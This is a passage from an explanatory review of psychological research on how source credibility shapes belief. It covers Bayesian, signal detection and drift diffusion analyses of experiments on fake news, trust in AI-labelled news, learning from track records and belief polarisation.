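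Reading an argument this way can be reasonable. If a sentence has two meanings, an honest expert is more likely than a salesman to have used it in the sense that would justify her conclusion. But the reader risks counting the source twice, once when interpreting the argument and again when deciding how much weight to give the expert's endorsement. The source changes expectations here, as in the prior-belief account, but the expectations are about what the argument means.

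A highly credible source can be less persuasive than a less credible one. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, identified conditions in which high credibility increased persuasion, reduced it or made no difference, and suggested that the audience's initial opinion mattered. They explained this through the thoughts that people have in response to a message. Someone who already agrees, for instance, might think of more supporting arguments when a less credible speaker seems to need the help. The simple forms of the evidence and prior accounts don't predict this, since both imply that a more credible supporter should be more persuasive.

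Collins and colleagues found that a nurse who recommends valium for coughs loses influence over what people think of a heart drug. They argue that dual-process theories can easily explain why people believe a nurse, but have more trouble explaining this loss of influence. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin suggest a dual-process answer, in which people may use the quality of a message to judge the speaker's expertise, then rely on that expertise as a shortcut. This is a simpler version of what the Bayesian models describe, so surprising claims may not be the best way to decide between the theories.

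### Strong and weak arguments from good and bad sources

A better test varies both the source and the argument. Hahn and colleagues did this in two experiments, one about a fictitious energy drink called FIZZ. Participants read either facts and figures about the drink or anonymous personal opinions. The material came from either an independent consumer watchdog or a circular email with a sensational-sounding address. Because the drink made no difference to participants' lives, the Elaboration Likelihood Model would suggest that they should rely mostly on the source.

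Participants used both the source and the argument. Strong arguments from reliable sources were also more convincing than the sum of the two separate effects would suggest. Hahn and colleagues had predicted this interaction from the transmission formula. It weakens the idea that people choose between the source and the argument, or simply add the two together. It is weaker evidence against the prior account, because a change in the prior alone can produce the same pattern in ratings.

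*Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* (Madsen and Wong, 2023) tested the two theories against each other with 260 people. Participants read about a woman choosing between two products, stocks or racehorses, and a man who advised her to pick one. Madsen and Wong varied the quality of his argument and whether he was honest and well informed. They also described the woman as either experienced and highly motivated or neither, to vary how carefully she would think. Participants then judged how likely she was to take the advice.

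Madsen and Wong assumed that the woman began at 50 per cent. From that starting point, reliable advisers raised the figure by 26 points on average and unreliable ones lowered it by 17. Strong arguments raised it by 11 points and weak ones lowered it by 1. Both the source and the argument mattered whether or not the woman was likely to think carefully, as the Bayesian model predicts. Adding her motivation and experience to a statistical model of the answers increased the variation it explained from 55 to 56 per cent.

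An interaction between source and argument appeared only when the woman was motivated and experienced. In that condition, a strong argument was worth 19 points more than a weak one when the adviser was reliable, and 8 points more when the adviser was unreliable. Madsen and Wong suggest that it takes effort to discount a good argument because of who made it, and that people who make less effort add their impressions of the source and the argument. If so, Bayesian models have left out the role of effort, which dual-process theories include.

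The experiment varied how carefully a fictional woman would think, not how carefully the participants thought. Participants could think hard about what a careless person would do, so their answers may show how people expect others to respond to advice, which could differ from how they respond themselves. The design also gave the source two statements and the argument only one, so the source's larger effect doesn't mean that sources generally matter more than arguments.

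Madsen's earlier test with American presidential candidates was more direct, because participants supplied both probabilities in the likelihood ratio themselves. On average, their estimates closely predicted how far Donald Trump's support for a policy would lower belief that it was good. If trust changed only the prior, there would be no reason to expect these estimates to predict the final belief so well. However, Madsen and Wong point out that the model predicted individual responses less accurately than averages. The average can match the model well even when people reason in quite different ways, including some who average the information and some who just dislike the politician.

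### When people know how reliable a source is

People bring their own views of politicians and nurses to an experiment, so it's hard to say how much weight they ought to give to what each one says. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* avoids this problem by telling participants exactly how often each source is truthful. In its main study, 204 people repeatedly chose between two slot machines and had to work out which was better. One machine paid out 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. Participants never saw whether they had won, but were told by one of three computerised agents. The first agent always told the truth, the second did so 75 per cent of the time, and the third 50 per cent. Participants had to pass a quiz on the instructions before they started.

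Reports from an agent that lies half the time carry no information, so the players should have ignored them. But they were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a machine again after this agent reported a win than after it reported a loss.

In the study, an agent's influence is how far its report moved the log odds of choosing the same machine again. It was about 1.47 for the fully truthful agent, 0.45 for the one that was right 75 per cent of the time, and 0.23 for the useless one. Because the agents were passing on the result of a play, we can compare these figures with the influence the transmission formula says each agent should have had. The table shows that expected influence, as a share of the fully truthful agent's, for a player who knew the two payout rates but not which machine was which.

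| How often the agent told the truth | Share of influence under Bayes' rule | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.16 |

This standard is only approximate because the players didn't know the payout rates. But the useless agent should have had no influence, regardless of the rates. Simulations in the study indicate that learning from this agent made players worse at finding the better machine. Players also learned more from the fully truthful agent than the study's Bayesian models predicted, especially just after the useless agent had reported on the same pair of machines. The truthful agent's reports may have seemed more valuable by contrast.

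Players gave the useless agent too much weight, whereas people in the taxi experiment gave a fairly good witness too little. A tendency to treat sources as more alike than they are would explain both errors, but not the extra weight that players gave to the fully truthful agent. Certainty may be a special case, because people don't have to wonder whether to believe a source that never lies.

The players may also have misunderstood the useless agent. They were told in the instructions that it lied half the time, but not that this made its reports worthless. Someone could reasonably but wrongly think that a source that is right half the time deserves half as much attention. In an earlier study, 104 people showed no sign of learning from an agent that told the truth half the time. They had to keep track of only one pair of machines at a time, while players in the main study had to keep track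 of three. People may therefore be able to ignore a useless source when they have little else to think about.

Good news from unreliable agents had more influence than bad news. Players learned from reports of wins by the two agents that sometimes lied, but there was no clear sign that they learned from the same agents' reports of losses. A habit of sticking with the same machine could produce this pattern, because the habit and a report of a win both favour repeating a choice. But further simulations showed that the habit couldn't explain why good news had a greater relative advantage when it came from less reliable agents. Players seem to have believed a dubious agent when it said they had won and suspected a lie when it said they had lost. If people treat dubious political news the same way, telling them that a source is unreliable may protect them least from the stories they like.

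Despite these errors, the slot-machine results are some of the best evidence that credibility changes the weight of a message. An agent's truthfulness was no guide to which machine was better, so it gave players no reason to change their prior beliefs. It mattered only once the agent had reported a win or a loss, when more truthful agents had more influence. The mechanic's expertise likewise raised the price of one car and lowered the price of another. Deference is a poor explanation for the slot-machine results, because players earned a bonus for real wins and had nothing to gain by humouring a computer. It might explain the car prices, since a student could go along with a mechanic without believing him.

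Findings from slot machine experiments may not carry over to ordinary claims about health or politics, where a famous name can bring its own associations. Collins and colleagues used ordinary claims, but their sources always asserted them and never denied them. A stronger test would have the nurse tell some readers that valium is good for a cough and tell others that it isn't, and have the drug addict do the same. If trust changes how much weight readers give the message, the nurse should shift their belief further than the addict does, whether she affirms or denies the claim. If her name only raises their prior belief in the claim, they should find it more believable even when she denies it.

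## Do trusted sources make people more accurate, or only readier to say "true"?

To test whether trusted sources make people more accurate, an experiment has to include both true and false statements and score them separately. Readers who agreed with everything a nurse said would get every answer wrong if the nurse made only false claims, such as that valium cures coughs, and every answer right if the nurse made only true ones, such as that a safe vaccine is safe. Neither result would show whether trust had made them any better at telling true from false.

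### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists analyse such counts with signal detection theory, which assumes that every statement seems true to some degree. True statements seem truer on average, but some false statements seem truer than some true ones. A reader answers "true" whenever a statement seems true enough to pass her threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she accepts more true statements and more false ones. She gets better at telling them apart only if the two kinds come to seem more different to her.

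The theory estimates sensitivity and threshold from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of true statements that a person calls true. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false statements that the person calls true. Truth sensitivity, d′, and the acceptance threshold, c, are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Someone who accepts 99 per cent of true statements and 1 per cent of false ones has a d′ of 4.65 and a c of 0, while someone who accepts 99 per cent of both has a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.33. A positive c means a person is reluctant to say "true", and a negative c means they say it readily.

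Suppose a reader judges some statements from a source she distrusts and others from a source she trusts, with these results:

| Source | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusted | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Trusted | 75% | 46% | 0.77 | −0.29 |

If a participant judges 100 true and 100 false statements from each source, she accepts 15 more of the true statements from the source she trusts, but also 16 more of the false ones. She therefore judges 129 of the trusted source's statements correctly, compared with 130 of the distrusted source's. Her ability to tell true statements from false ones (her sensitivity) hardly changes, but her threshold for answering "true" is 0.42 lower for the trusted source. A researcher who tested only true statements would miss this and report that trust had improved her accuracy by 15 points.

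Batailler, Brannon and colleagues (2022), in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, thought it likely that people accept what trusted sources tell them and dismiss what distrusted ones tell them, whether or not it is true. That would change people's threshold for saying "true" without necessarily making them better at judging the content.

They also pointed out that people trust different sources. If Democrats trust CNN and Republicans trust Fox News, each group will have a low threshold for believing one channel and a high one for believing the other. The two groups could disagree about a large share of the news even if they were equally good at telling true reports from false ones.

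### When the source is a clue to the truth

In practice, people see statements from many sources mixed together, and some sources are right more often than others. Suppose the same reader sees 100 true statements and 100 false ones in a single feed. Trusted sources made 80 of the true statements and 20 of the false ones, and distrusted sources made the rest. She accepts 60 of the 80 true statements from trusted sources and 12 of the 20 from distrusted ones, for a total of 72. She also accepts about 9 of the 20 false statements from trusted sources and 24 of the 80 from distrusted ones, for a total of about 33.

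A researcher who ignored the sources and put these totals into the formula would get a d′ of 1.02. Yet the reader is no better at judging content than before, since her sensitivity is still just under 0.8 for each kind of source. She makes fewer mistakes because the source is a clue to the truth, and her lower threshold for trusted sources takes advantage of it. How much she gains depends on who makes the true statements:

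| True statements from trusted sources | False statements from trusted sources | True accepted | False accepted | Pooled d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 72% | 33% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 50% | 68% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 80% | 63% | 43% | 0.51 |

In the bottom row, the reader trusts the wrong sources, and she would do better if she couldn't see their names. The middle row is slightly below 0.78 because a threshold that moves for reasons unrelated to the truth adds a little noise to her answers.

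The gain in the top row is real, and for many purposes it's what matters. A patient who avoids quack remedies because she trusts her doctor is better off, even if she couldn't have spotted them herself. But the gain lasts only as long as the people she trusts are reliable. Batailler and colleagues warn against mistaking accuracy that comes from using source cues in a particular environment for a general ability to tell true news from false.

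The way researchers choose their materials makes it easy to confuse greater accuracy with greater readiness to say "true". Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, point out that studies of fake news commonly show false statements with a dubious outlet and true ones with a mainstream outlet. This pairing matches what people find online, but it means participants can score well by relying on either the statement or the outlet's name.

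The problem affects one of Batailler and colleagues' own findings. They reanalysed experiments on news headlines and found that people who did better on a short test of careful reasoning had a higher d′. Those people may have been better at noticing that a story made no sense, or that it came from an unfamiliar website. Gawronski and colleagues therefore left out the sources in four experiments with 2,423 people. Participants could still tell true statements from false ones to a considerable extent, so at least part of their ability doesn't depend on seeing a source.

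*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* reports preregistered experiments in which participants judged current news more accurately when they could see its source. The outlets' records of accuracy were real, so this result looks like the top row of the table. Encouraging people to search online, however, increased belief in both true news and false or misleading news, as a lower threshold for saying "true" would.

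### Tests of the prediction

A proper test of Batailler and colleagues' prediction would attribute the same true and false statements to trusted sources for some people and distrusted ones for others. Such tests are rare. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that separates truth sensitivity, a person's overall threshold for accepting claims, and "myside bias", the tendency to accept claims that suit one's own views. Source credibility is not one of these factors but could affect any of them.

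In *The role of analytical reasoning and source credibility*, Pehlivanoglu, Lin and colleagues (2021) varied the source of an article independently of whether it was true. They gave six real and six fake articles to 292 students, then repeated the study with another 357. Some students saw all twelve articles under the names of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and NPR. Others saw them under the names of True Pundit, Red State and Conservative Daily News. If trusted names lower the threshold for judging an article real, they should make students better at recognising real articles and worse at recognising fake ones.

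The results matched only half of this prediction, and not consistently. In the second study, but not the first, students who did poorly on a reasoning test recognised real articles more often when the source was credible. Credible sources didn't make students in the second study noticeably worse at recognising fake articles, whatever their reasoning score.

But the design gave the source little chance to influence the students' judgments. Each student saw only good outlets or only bad ones, so nothing drew attention to the difference. The students also had to spend at least a minute on each article, which gave them plenty of content to judge. And the gap in credibility was modest, since students in a pilot study had rated the good outlets at about 7 out of 10 and the bad ones at about 4.4.

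The results of other experiments look more like a change in threshold. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues describe a study by Luo and colleagues in which a large number of Facebook likes made people better at recognising real headlines and worse at recognising fake ones. Likes indicate popularity more than expertise, but they affected belief as Batailler and colleagues expected a trusted source would. In the earlier experiment with invented American news outlets, describing an outlet as credible also raised ratings of both misleading and factual headlines.

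One study seems to contradict the prediction. Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024), in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, had 415 Americans use a simulated social network with 40 true posts and 40 false ones. About half the participants saw a badge on each account with a credibility score from 0 to 100. Participants later rated how true each claim was. Those who had seen badges believed the true claims more and the false claims less, and their ratings distinguished true claims from false ones better whatever cut-off the researchers used to count a claim as rated true.

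Some of this improvement may have come from people using the badges as clues. Accounts that posted true claims had an average score of 55, compared with 42 for those that posted false ones. Given one true and one false claim, someone who knew only the accounts' scores could pick the true one about two times in three. Prike and colleagues think the link between scores and truth was too weak to explain the whole improvement. They suggest that the badges also made people think harder about whether each post was true.

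Every post had at least one comment that correctly confirmed or refuted it, so participants who paid more attention to the comments would have become more accurate. Participants also had their own credibility scores, which fell if they shared falsehoods. They no longer saw the badges when they rated the claims at the end. The study is therefore good evidence that a system of credibility scores can improve sensitivity, but the improvement may have had little to do with trusting one account more than another.

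### Three explanations for a lower threshold

A trusted source that works entirely as evidence would lower c and leave d′ unchanged. So even if better experiments find this pattern, we couldn't conclude that trust changes only how readily people say "true", or that it changes their prior beliefs.

To see why, imagine a reader who follows Bayes' rule. She combines her prior odds with the likelihood ratio of the source's assertion and with whatever she can tell from the content of the claim. She says "true" if the final odds are high enough. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, her measured threshold is then

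c = [log(required odds) − log(prior odds) − log(source's likelihood ratio)] / d′

The required odds are the lowest odds at which she will say "true". Each term in the brackets corresponds to one of the three accounts of trust. Lowering the required odds, raising the prior odds and raising the source's likelihood ratio all reduce c without changing d′.

In the worked example, c fell by 0.42. Multiplying this by a d′ of 0.78 gives a change of 0.33 in log odds, or a factor of about 1.4. Trust could have produced this change in three ways. The trusted source's word may have had a likelihood ratio 1.4 times as high as the distrusted source's. The reader's prior odds may have been 1.4 times as high before the trusted source made its claim. Or her threshold for saying "true" may have been a 50 per cent likelihood for the distrusted source's claims and 42 per cent for the trusted source's. In all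 three cases she would accept 75 per cent of the trusted source's true statements and 46 per cent of its false ones.

A source's word can be good evidence without improving d′. If the source asserts every statement in the experiment, true or false, its word adds the same support to each. It would help the reader tell true from false only if the source asserted more of the true statements than of the false ones, as in the mixed feed.

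The same pattern appears when experimenters try to change people's prior beliefs. In Schmidt and Heck's third experiment, c for unfamiliar statements works out at 0.19 among people told that a quarter of the statements were true and −0.19 among those told that three quarters were, while d′ is almost the same in both groups (0.27 and 0.26). Batailler and colleagues note that the effect of repetition on c also has two possible explanations. A familiar headline may make people less strict, or it may seem truer to them without making them less strict.

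A change in d′ would be more informative, because none of the three terms can change d′ when people judge statements from a single source. If people were better at telling a trusted source's true statements from its false ones, they might be reading that source more closely, and if they were worse, they might have stopped checking its claims.

### Response times

How long people take to answer may help separate the explanations. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, compares the standard model of response times to a tug-of-war. A person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries, here "true" and "false". The drift rate is how fast, and in which direction, the evidence moves on average. The starting point is the total before any evidence arrives. On a scale from 0 ("false") to 1 ("true"), a person with no initial leaning starts at 0.5. A cautious person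 sets the boundaries further apart and takes longer to decide.

A higher starting point and a higher drift rate both lead to more "true" answers, but they affect response times differently. The starting point matters most for quick answers, because little evidence has accumulated to outweigh it, while the drift rate affects how evidence accumulates for as long as the person is deciding. Researchers can therefore estimate the two separately from the full distribution of answers and response times.

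Krajbich also explains that if the model adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, its starting point corresponds to the prior belief in Bayes' rule. Suppose a reader answers as soon as she is 90 per cent sure either way. If she gives a claim a prior probability of 0.50, she starts halfway between the boundaries, and if she gives it 0.60, she starts 0.59 of the way from the "false" boundary to the "true" one. Trust should therefore move the starting point if it changes the prior, and the drift rate if it changes the strength of the evidence. In the news-feed experiments, people who had come to expect one kind of headline made quick mistakes about the other kind, which fits a change in the starting point.

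### News from official outlets and from individual accounts

Yang, Su and Kang (2025), in *The Trust Paradox of Authority and AI-Generated Content*, applied the model to sources. They showed 116 people in China short news items from authoritative outlets, such as *People's Daily Online*, and from "self-media" (individual accounts on platforms such as Douyin and WeChat). One group read items labelled as written by humans, and the other read items labelled as AI-generated. Participants pressed a key as quickly as they could to say whether they trusted each item.

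| Label | Outlet | Items trusted | Average time | Drift rate towards "trust" | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Self-media | 52% | 8.0 s | 0.041 | 0.475 |
| Human | Authoritative | 85% | 6.5 s | 0.529 | 0.522 |
| AI | Self-media | 54% | 8.2 s | 0.066 | 0.496 |
| AI | Authoritative | 77% | 8.0 s | 0.359 | 0.502 |

For news by humans, an authoritative outlet raised both the drift rate and the starting point, but the change in drift rate mattered far more. Yang and colleagues don't report how far apart the boundaries were, but a distance of 3.3 roughly reproduces the trust rates for these items. With that distance, the change in starting point alone would raise the share of trusted items from 51 to 56 per cent, while the change in drift rate alone would raise it to 83 per cent.

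The AI label reduced the advantage of authoritative outlets on both measures and barely changed trust in self-media. People still trusted AI-generated news much more when it came from an authoritative outlet than when it came from self-media, although the study's abstract suggests the opposite.

On the simple Bayesian reading, these results favour the evidence account, with a small role for prior belief. But Yang and colleagues appear to have used real articles from each kind of outlet, instead of putting different names on the same text. The articles from *People's Daily Online* may have had more believable content, which would raise the drift rate even if readers ignored the name. The starting point is also puzzling because the labels were below the text, so a person who read from top to bottom would see the source only after taking in most of the evidence. Some participants may have looked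 at the label first.

The study also can't show whether authoritative outlets made anyone more accurate, because Yang and colleagues measured how often people trusted the news but didn't compare their answers for true and false items. A drift rate towards "trust" doesn't measure truth sensitivity, because it can rise by the same amount for true and false news, in which case people accept more of both.

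### Choosing whom to ask

In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) used the same kind of model with 102 Colombian students. The students read 30 imaginary situations in which they needed factual or personal guidance, and moved a slider to show whether they would rather consult an AI system, such as ChatGPT, or a person. The average drift rate was −1.26 (towards the AI) for factual questions and 0.70 (towards the person) for personal ones. The starting point was 0.52 for both.

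Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that the students' preferences came from how they accumulated evidence, not from an initial bias. However, their model let the drift rate and the boundaries vary between situations but kept the same starting point for all of them, so it could not have shown a difference in starting point between factual and personal questions. Such a difference would be unlikely anyway, because the students couldn't know what kind of question it was until they had read it. The starting point of 0.52 does suggest that they had no strong general preference for humans or AI before reading.

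The drift rates also correlated with where students put the slider, at an average of 0.74 within each student's answers. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas treat this as support for the model. However, they estimated the drift rates from choices that were also taken from the slider, so some agreement was bound to appear.

In this study, students chose whom to consult, and the drift rates measure how strong their preference was. The students never judged whether anything was true, so the drift rates don't measure how much weight they would give to the AI's answers. Someone may prefer to ask a chatbot about tax law because it is quick, and still doubt its answer.

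### Problems with reading the model as Bayes' rule

Even a perfect experiment on response times would leave some doubt about whether a higher starting point reflected a higher prior belief or a willingness to say "true" on less evidence. Moving the starting point up has exactly the same effect as moving both boundaries down by the same amount. Krajbich notes that researchers often use the starting point to represent response bias, such as a habit of repeating the last answer. The starting point therefore can't distinguish a reader who expects a doctor to be right from one who is reluctant to contradict her.

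The source might also affect the starting point even if readers treat its word purely as evidence. A reader can notice at once that a doctor is making a claim, then spend several seconds thinking about the claim itself. She would already be leaning towards "true" when she began thinking about it, so the model would estimate a higher starting point.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*, Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which people sorted images into categories, some more likely than others. Earlier work had usually attributed the effect of such probabilities to the starting point. This study also used recordings of brain activity, which varied with the quality of the visual evidence on each trial, to help estimate the model, and found that prior probability mainly changed the drift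 rate. Diaz and colleagues suggest that people interpreted what they saw in favour of the more likely category.

Sorting images takes much less time than judging a news story, so the result may not carry over, but readers could easily do something similar. Someone who expects a professor to be right may read an ambiguous sentence in the way that makes it true, as people did in Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment. Each ambiguous phrase would then push the total further towards "true", and the reader's expectation would raise the drift rate. Yang and colleagues' finding that trusted sources raise the drift rate is therefore some evidence against a simple head start, but much weaker evidence that readers treat the source's word as a reason to believe the claim.

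### When people already know the facts

All these methods assume that a person who answers "true" is reporting a belief about the world, or at least a leaning towards one. Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues (2023), in *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true*, tested how people judge a report when they already know the facts. In one scenario, a journalist learns that 463 people attended a politician's rally and reports that 500 did. Participants judged whether the report was true. They knew both numbers, so trust in the journalist couldn't change their estimate of the crowd.

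In the main experiment, 509 Americans judged 24 such scenarios. The source was trying either to inform people accurately or to deceive them, for example by making the politician look popular. The odds that participants would call the report true were about 13 times as high when the source meant to inform. At that ratio, someone who called half of the deceivers' reports true would call 93 per cent of the honest sources' reports true.

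The experiment also varied whether the number was round. Participants were more likely to call "500" true than "499", even though 499 was closer to the real figure. They seem to have understood 500 as an approximation and 499 as an exact count that was wrong. This result is less certain than the effect of deception, because it did not appear in three smaller preliminary studies.

An earlier part of the research used real scientific findings and slanted news reports about them. For example, participants read that unsafe abortions cause between 4.7 and 13.2 per cent of maternal deaths worldwide, then read a report that "up to 13.2% of maternal deaths can be attributed to abortion". Among 672 Republicans and Democrats, the more a person thought an outlet was trying to mislead its audience, the more likely they were to call its report false (r = −0.56). Either judgment could influence the other,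 since people who think a report is false may infer that the outlet meant to mislead them. The rally experiment avoids this problem by telling participants the source's intention.

Changes in prior belief or in the weight of the evidence can't explain these answers, because people already knew the facts. Handley-Miner and colleagues suggest that people use the word "false" partly to warn others about a source. Another possibility is that the source's intention affects what people take the claim to mean. When an honest journalist says "500 people" came, readers may take it to mean "about 500", which is close enough. They may take the same claim from someone trying to inflate the number to mean "at least 500", which is wrong.

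This resembles the idea that trust lowers the threshold for saying "true". Participants appear to have held deceptive sources to a stricter standard of what counts as true. Politeness or deference doesn't explain the result, because participants had no reason to humour an imaginary journalist.

Handley-Miner and colleagues chose claims that were neither exactly right nor wildly wrong, and they wouldn't expect intentions to matter for claims outside that grey area. Participants in the main experiment saw honest and deceptive sources side by side, which may have made the difference larger, but a separate study that showed each person only one scenario found a similar effect. The sources differed in their intentions, not their expertise, so people might judge an honest but ignorant source more leniently than a deceptive expert.

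Two readers who agree about every fact in a news story about a political rally may still give opposite answers when a survey asks whether the story is true, because one trusts the newspaper's motives and the other doesn't. A researcher who wants to know what they believe about the rally would do better to ask how many people were there. This problem is probably small in experiments on simple trivia, such as which country produces the most hazelnuts, but it matters more for political news, where many reports are slanted or selective without being plainly false.

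## How do people decide which sources are credible?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave people a reason to trust or distrust a source, such as a job title or a stated rate of honesty. In ordinary life, people usually have to decide for themselves whether to trust a source. The best guide is a record of which of its past claims turned out to be true. Often no such record exists, and people judge the source by whether its claims sound right to them.

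### Learning from a track record

In *Whom to trust?*, Krogulska, Izdebska and colleagues (2023) had 72 students in Poland judge trivia statements while seeing the answers of two supposed earlier participants. One source was right 83 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The students started with 48 easy questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. They got about 90 per cent of these right, so they could usually tell when a source was wrong. They then answered 288 hard questions, on which they needed help.

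Afterwards, 47 students correctly named the better source and 24 named the other. But on the hard questions, they seemed to copy both sources about equally. Krogulska and colleagues measured copying as the drop in a student's acceptance threshold, c, when the source answered "true" rather than "false". In two further experiments, each with another 72 students, they replaced the easy questions with a chance to study the answers to all the hard ones. These students could also say that neither source was better.

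| Experiment | Named the better source | Named the random source | Named neither | Copying of better source | Copying of random source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy questions first) | 47 | 24 | – | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 2 (answers studied just before) | 29 | 6 | 37 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 3 (answers studied the day before) | 28 | 11 | 33 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The difference in copying was statistically significant only in the second experiment. Krogulska and colleagues conclude that people can act on what they have learned about a source only when they have a strong memory of the right answers to check the source against. This conclusion is less firmly supported than it would seem from the significance tests alone, because the difference was about as large in the first experiment (0.18) as in the second (0.17). The students in the first experiment varied more, so chance could more easily have produced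 the difference there.

Copying a random source also does little harm if you would otherwise be guessing. In the first experiment, truth sensitivity on the hard questions was 0.20 with the random source's answers, 0.25 with no answers, and 0.77 with the better source's answers. The students would have gained by copying the better source more often.

Sources can also be slanted or consistently wrong. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine living on an alien planet and judge whether a green or a blue policy was better. Each news station had five experts, who each endorsed one policy. Participants had to find out for themselves how each of the four kinds of station behaved. The last column shows what Bayes' rule implies when three experts endorse blue and two endorse green.

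| Station | Expert endorses blue when blue is better | Expert endorses blue when green is better | Probability that blue is better after a 3–2 vote for blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Biased towards blue | 90% | 50% | 19% |

The station biased toward blue is the hardest to interpret. If blue is better, nearly all of the station's experts should say so, so a narrow majority for blue is a sign that green is better. Similarly, when a party newspaper gives its own candidate only faint praise, a reader should take it as a sign that the opponent is better.

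In the first experiment, 123 Americans spent 28 rounds with each station and found out after every round which policy was better. They learned to follow the helpful station, give the random one only a little weight, and believe the reverse of what the opposite station reported. This is better evidence that people can treat a source as anti-reliable than the drops in belief that Collins and colleagues measured. Averaging can't explain why participants became surer of blue as more experts endorsed green.

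Participants had more trouble with bias. After the biased station reported a 3–2 vote for blue, they were almost undecided on average, although they should have favoured green. Another 111 people received less certain feedback, from a second panel whose members were each right 75 per cent of the time. This group only weakly treated the opposite station's reports as evidence for the other colour, and on average showed no clear sign of noticing the biased station's slant.

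People in both experiments tended to start out trusting. Schulz and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the first group's answers and estimated that participants had initially expected each expert to be right about 60 per cent of the time. With the weaker feedback, participants did worse than chance in their early rounds with the opposite station because they believed it.

### When nobody can check the answer

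Many claims are never checked. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) gives the example of whether Oswald murdered Kennedy, a single event that no later outcome will settle. A listener could assume that most sources are moderately reliable and not adjust her trust from there. Or she could raise or lower her trust in a source according to how well each claim fits what she already believes, as Collins and colleagues' participants did.

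If she does the latter, her prior belief affects how much weight she gives the evidence. Suppose a listener knows that only 5 per cent of herbal remedies of a certain kind work. A source insists, again and again, that one particular remedy does. She starts out mildly trusting, with an average estimate of 0.67 for the source's reliability. In Olsson and Angere's model, her trust and belief then change as follows:

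| Assertion | Trust beforehand | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 2.0 | 9.5% |
| Second | 0.52 | 1.1 | 10.4% |
| Third | 0.43 | 0.76 | 8.1% |

By the third assertion, the listener counts the source's word as evidence against the remedy. A researcher who studied only that assertion would find that her distrust affected the likelihood ratio, as the evidence account predicts. But she distrusts the source because of her prior belief about remedies. So a researcher could show that trust affects how people weigh a claim as evidence without showing that the trust came from evidence independent of their opinions.

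If she had kept her trust at 0.67, ten assertions would have made her 98 per cent sure that the remedy worked. Revising her trust protects her if the source is a quack, but it makes her miss the discovery if the source is a careful researcher who has found one of the few remedies that work. She can't tell which case she is in from the ten assertions, because they are the same in both.

In the simulations by Merdes and colleagues described earlier, revising trust in a source made listeners little more accurate unless they knew how many claims were true. Even then, it improved their judgments of sources more than their judgments of claims. When nearly all or nearly none of the claims were true, the Olsson–Angere listener's trust came close to the source's real reliability, but her beliefs about the claims improved much less.

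Judging sources by what one already knows has a serious limit. People who know a subject well can use that knowledge to find out which sources deserve trust, but they need sources less than newcomers do, and newcomers have little knowledge to judge them by.

Merdes and colleagues also point out a problem with the mathematically correct method, in which the listener starts from her original beliefs and reconsiders all of a source's reports together. Her initial trust in the source then affects how she weighs every report, and this influence does not fade as more reports come in.

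### How the same reports can drive people apart

If initial trust matters this much, two people who differ only in whom they trust can hear the same news and end up disagreeing. Suppose two viewers both give a claim a 50 per cent probability, then hear one television channel assert it and another deny it. The first viewer thinks the channel asserting it has an 80 per cent chance of being reliable and the other channel a 20 per cent chance, while the second viewer thinks the reverse. Neither thinks that either channel is lying. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the first viewer's belief in the claim rises to 86 per cent and the second's falls to 14 per cent.

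Psychologists often explain belief polarisation by biased assimilation, in which people's existing views on a question affect how they process evidence about it. Henderson and Gebharter (2021), in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use a Bayesian model to show that beliefs can diverge even without this bias if people start with different views of how reliable their sources are.

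Even a single source can split its audience if some listeners think it is wrong more often than right. Suppose two people are undecided about a claim, and one puts the source's reliability at 0.67 while the other puts it at 0.33. In Olsson and Angere's model, when the source first asserts the claim, the first person's confidence in it rises to 67 per cent and the second's falls to 33 per cent. If they also revise their trust in the source after each assertion, two more assertions move them to 90 and 10 per cent. Part of that gap comes from double counting when people update step by step. If they reconsidered all three assertions together, they would still end at 80 and 20 per cent.

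von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, simulated groups of 50 listeners who gathered their own evidence and also passed on their conclusions. When the evidence was right about two-thirds of the time, listeners who revised their trust reached the truth faster at first than those who kept it fixed, but the fixed-trust groups later overtook them. Some of the groups that revised their trust had split into two stable camps. Members of each camp could come to treat the other side's reports as evidence for their own view, although the simulation gave nobody a reason to prefer one answer.

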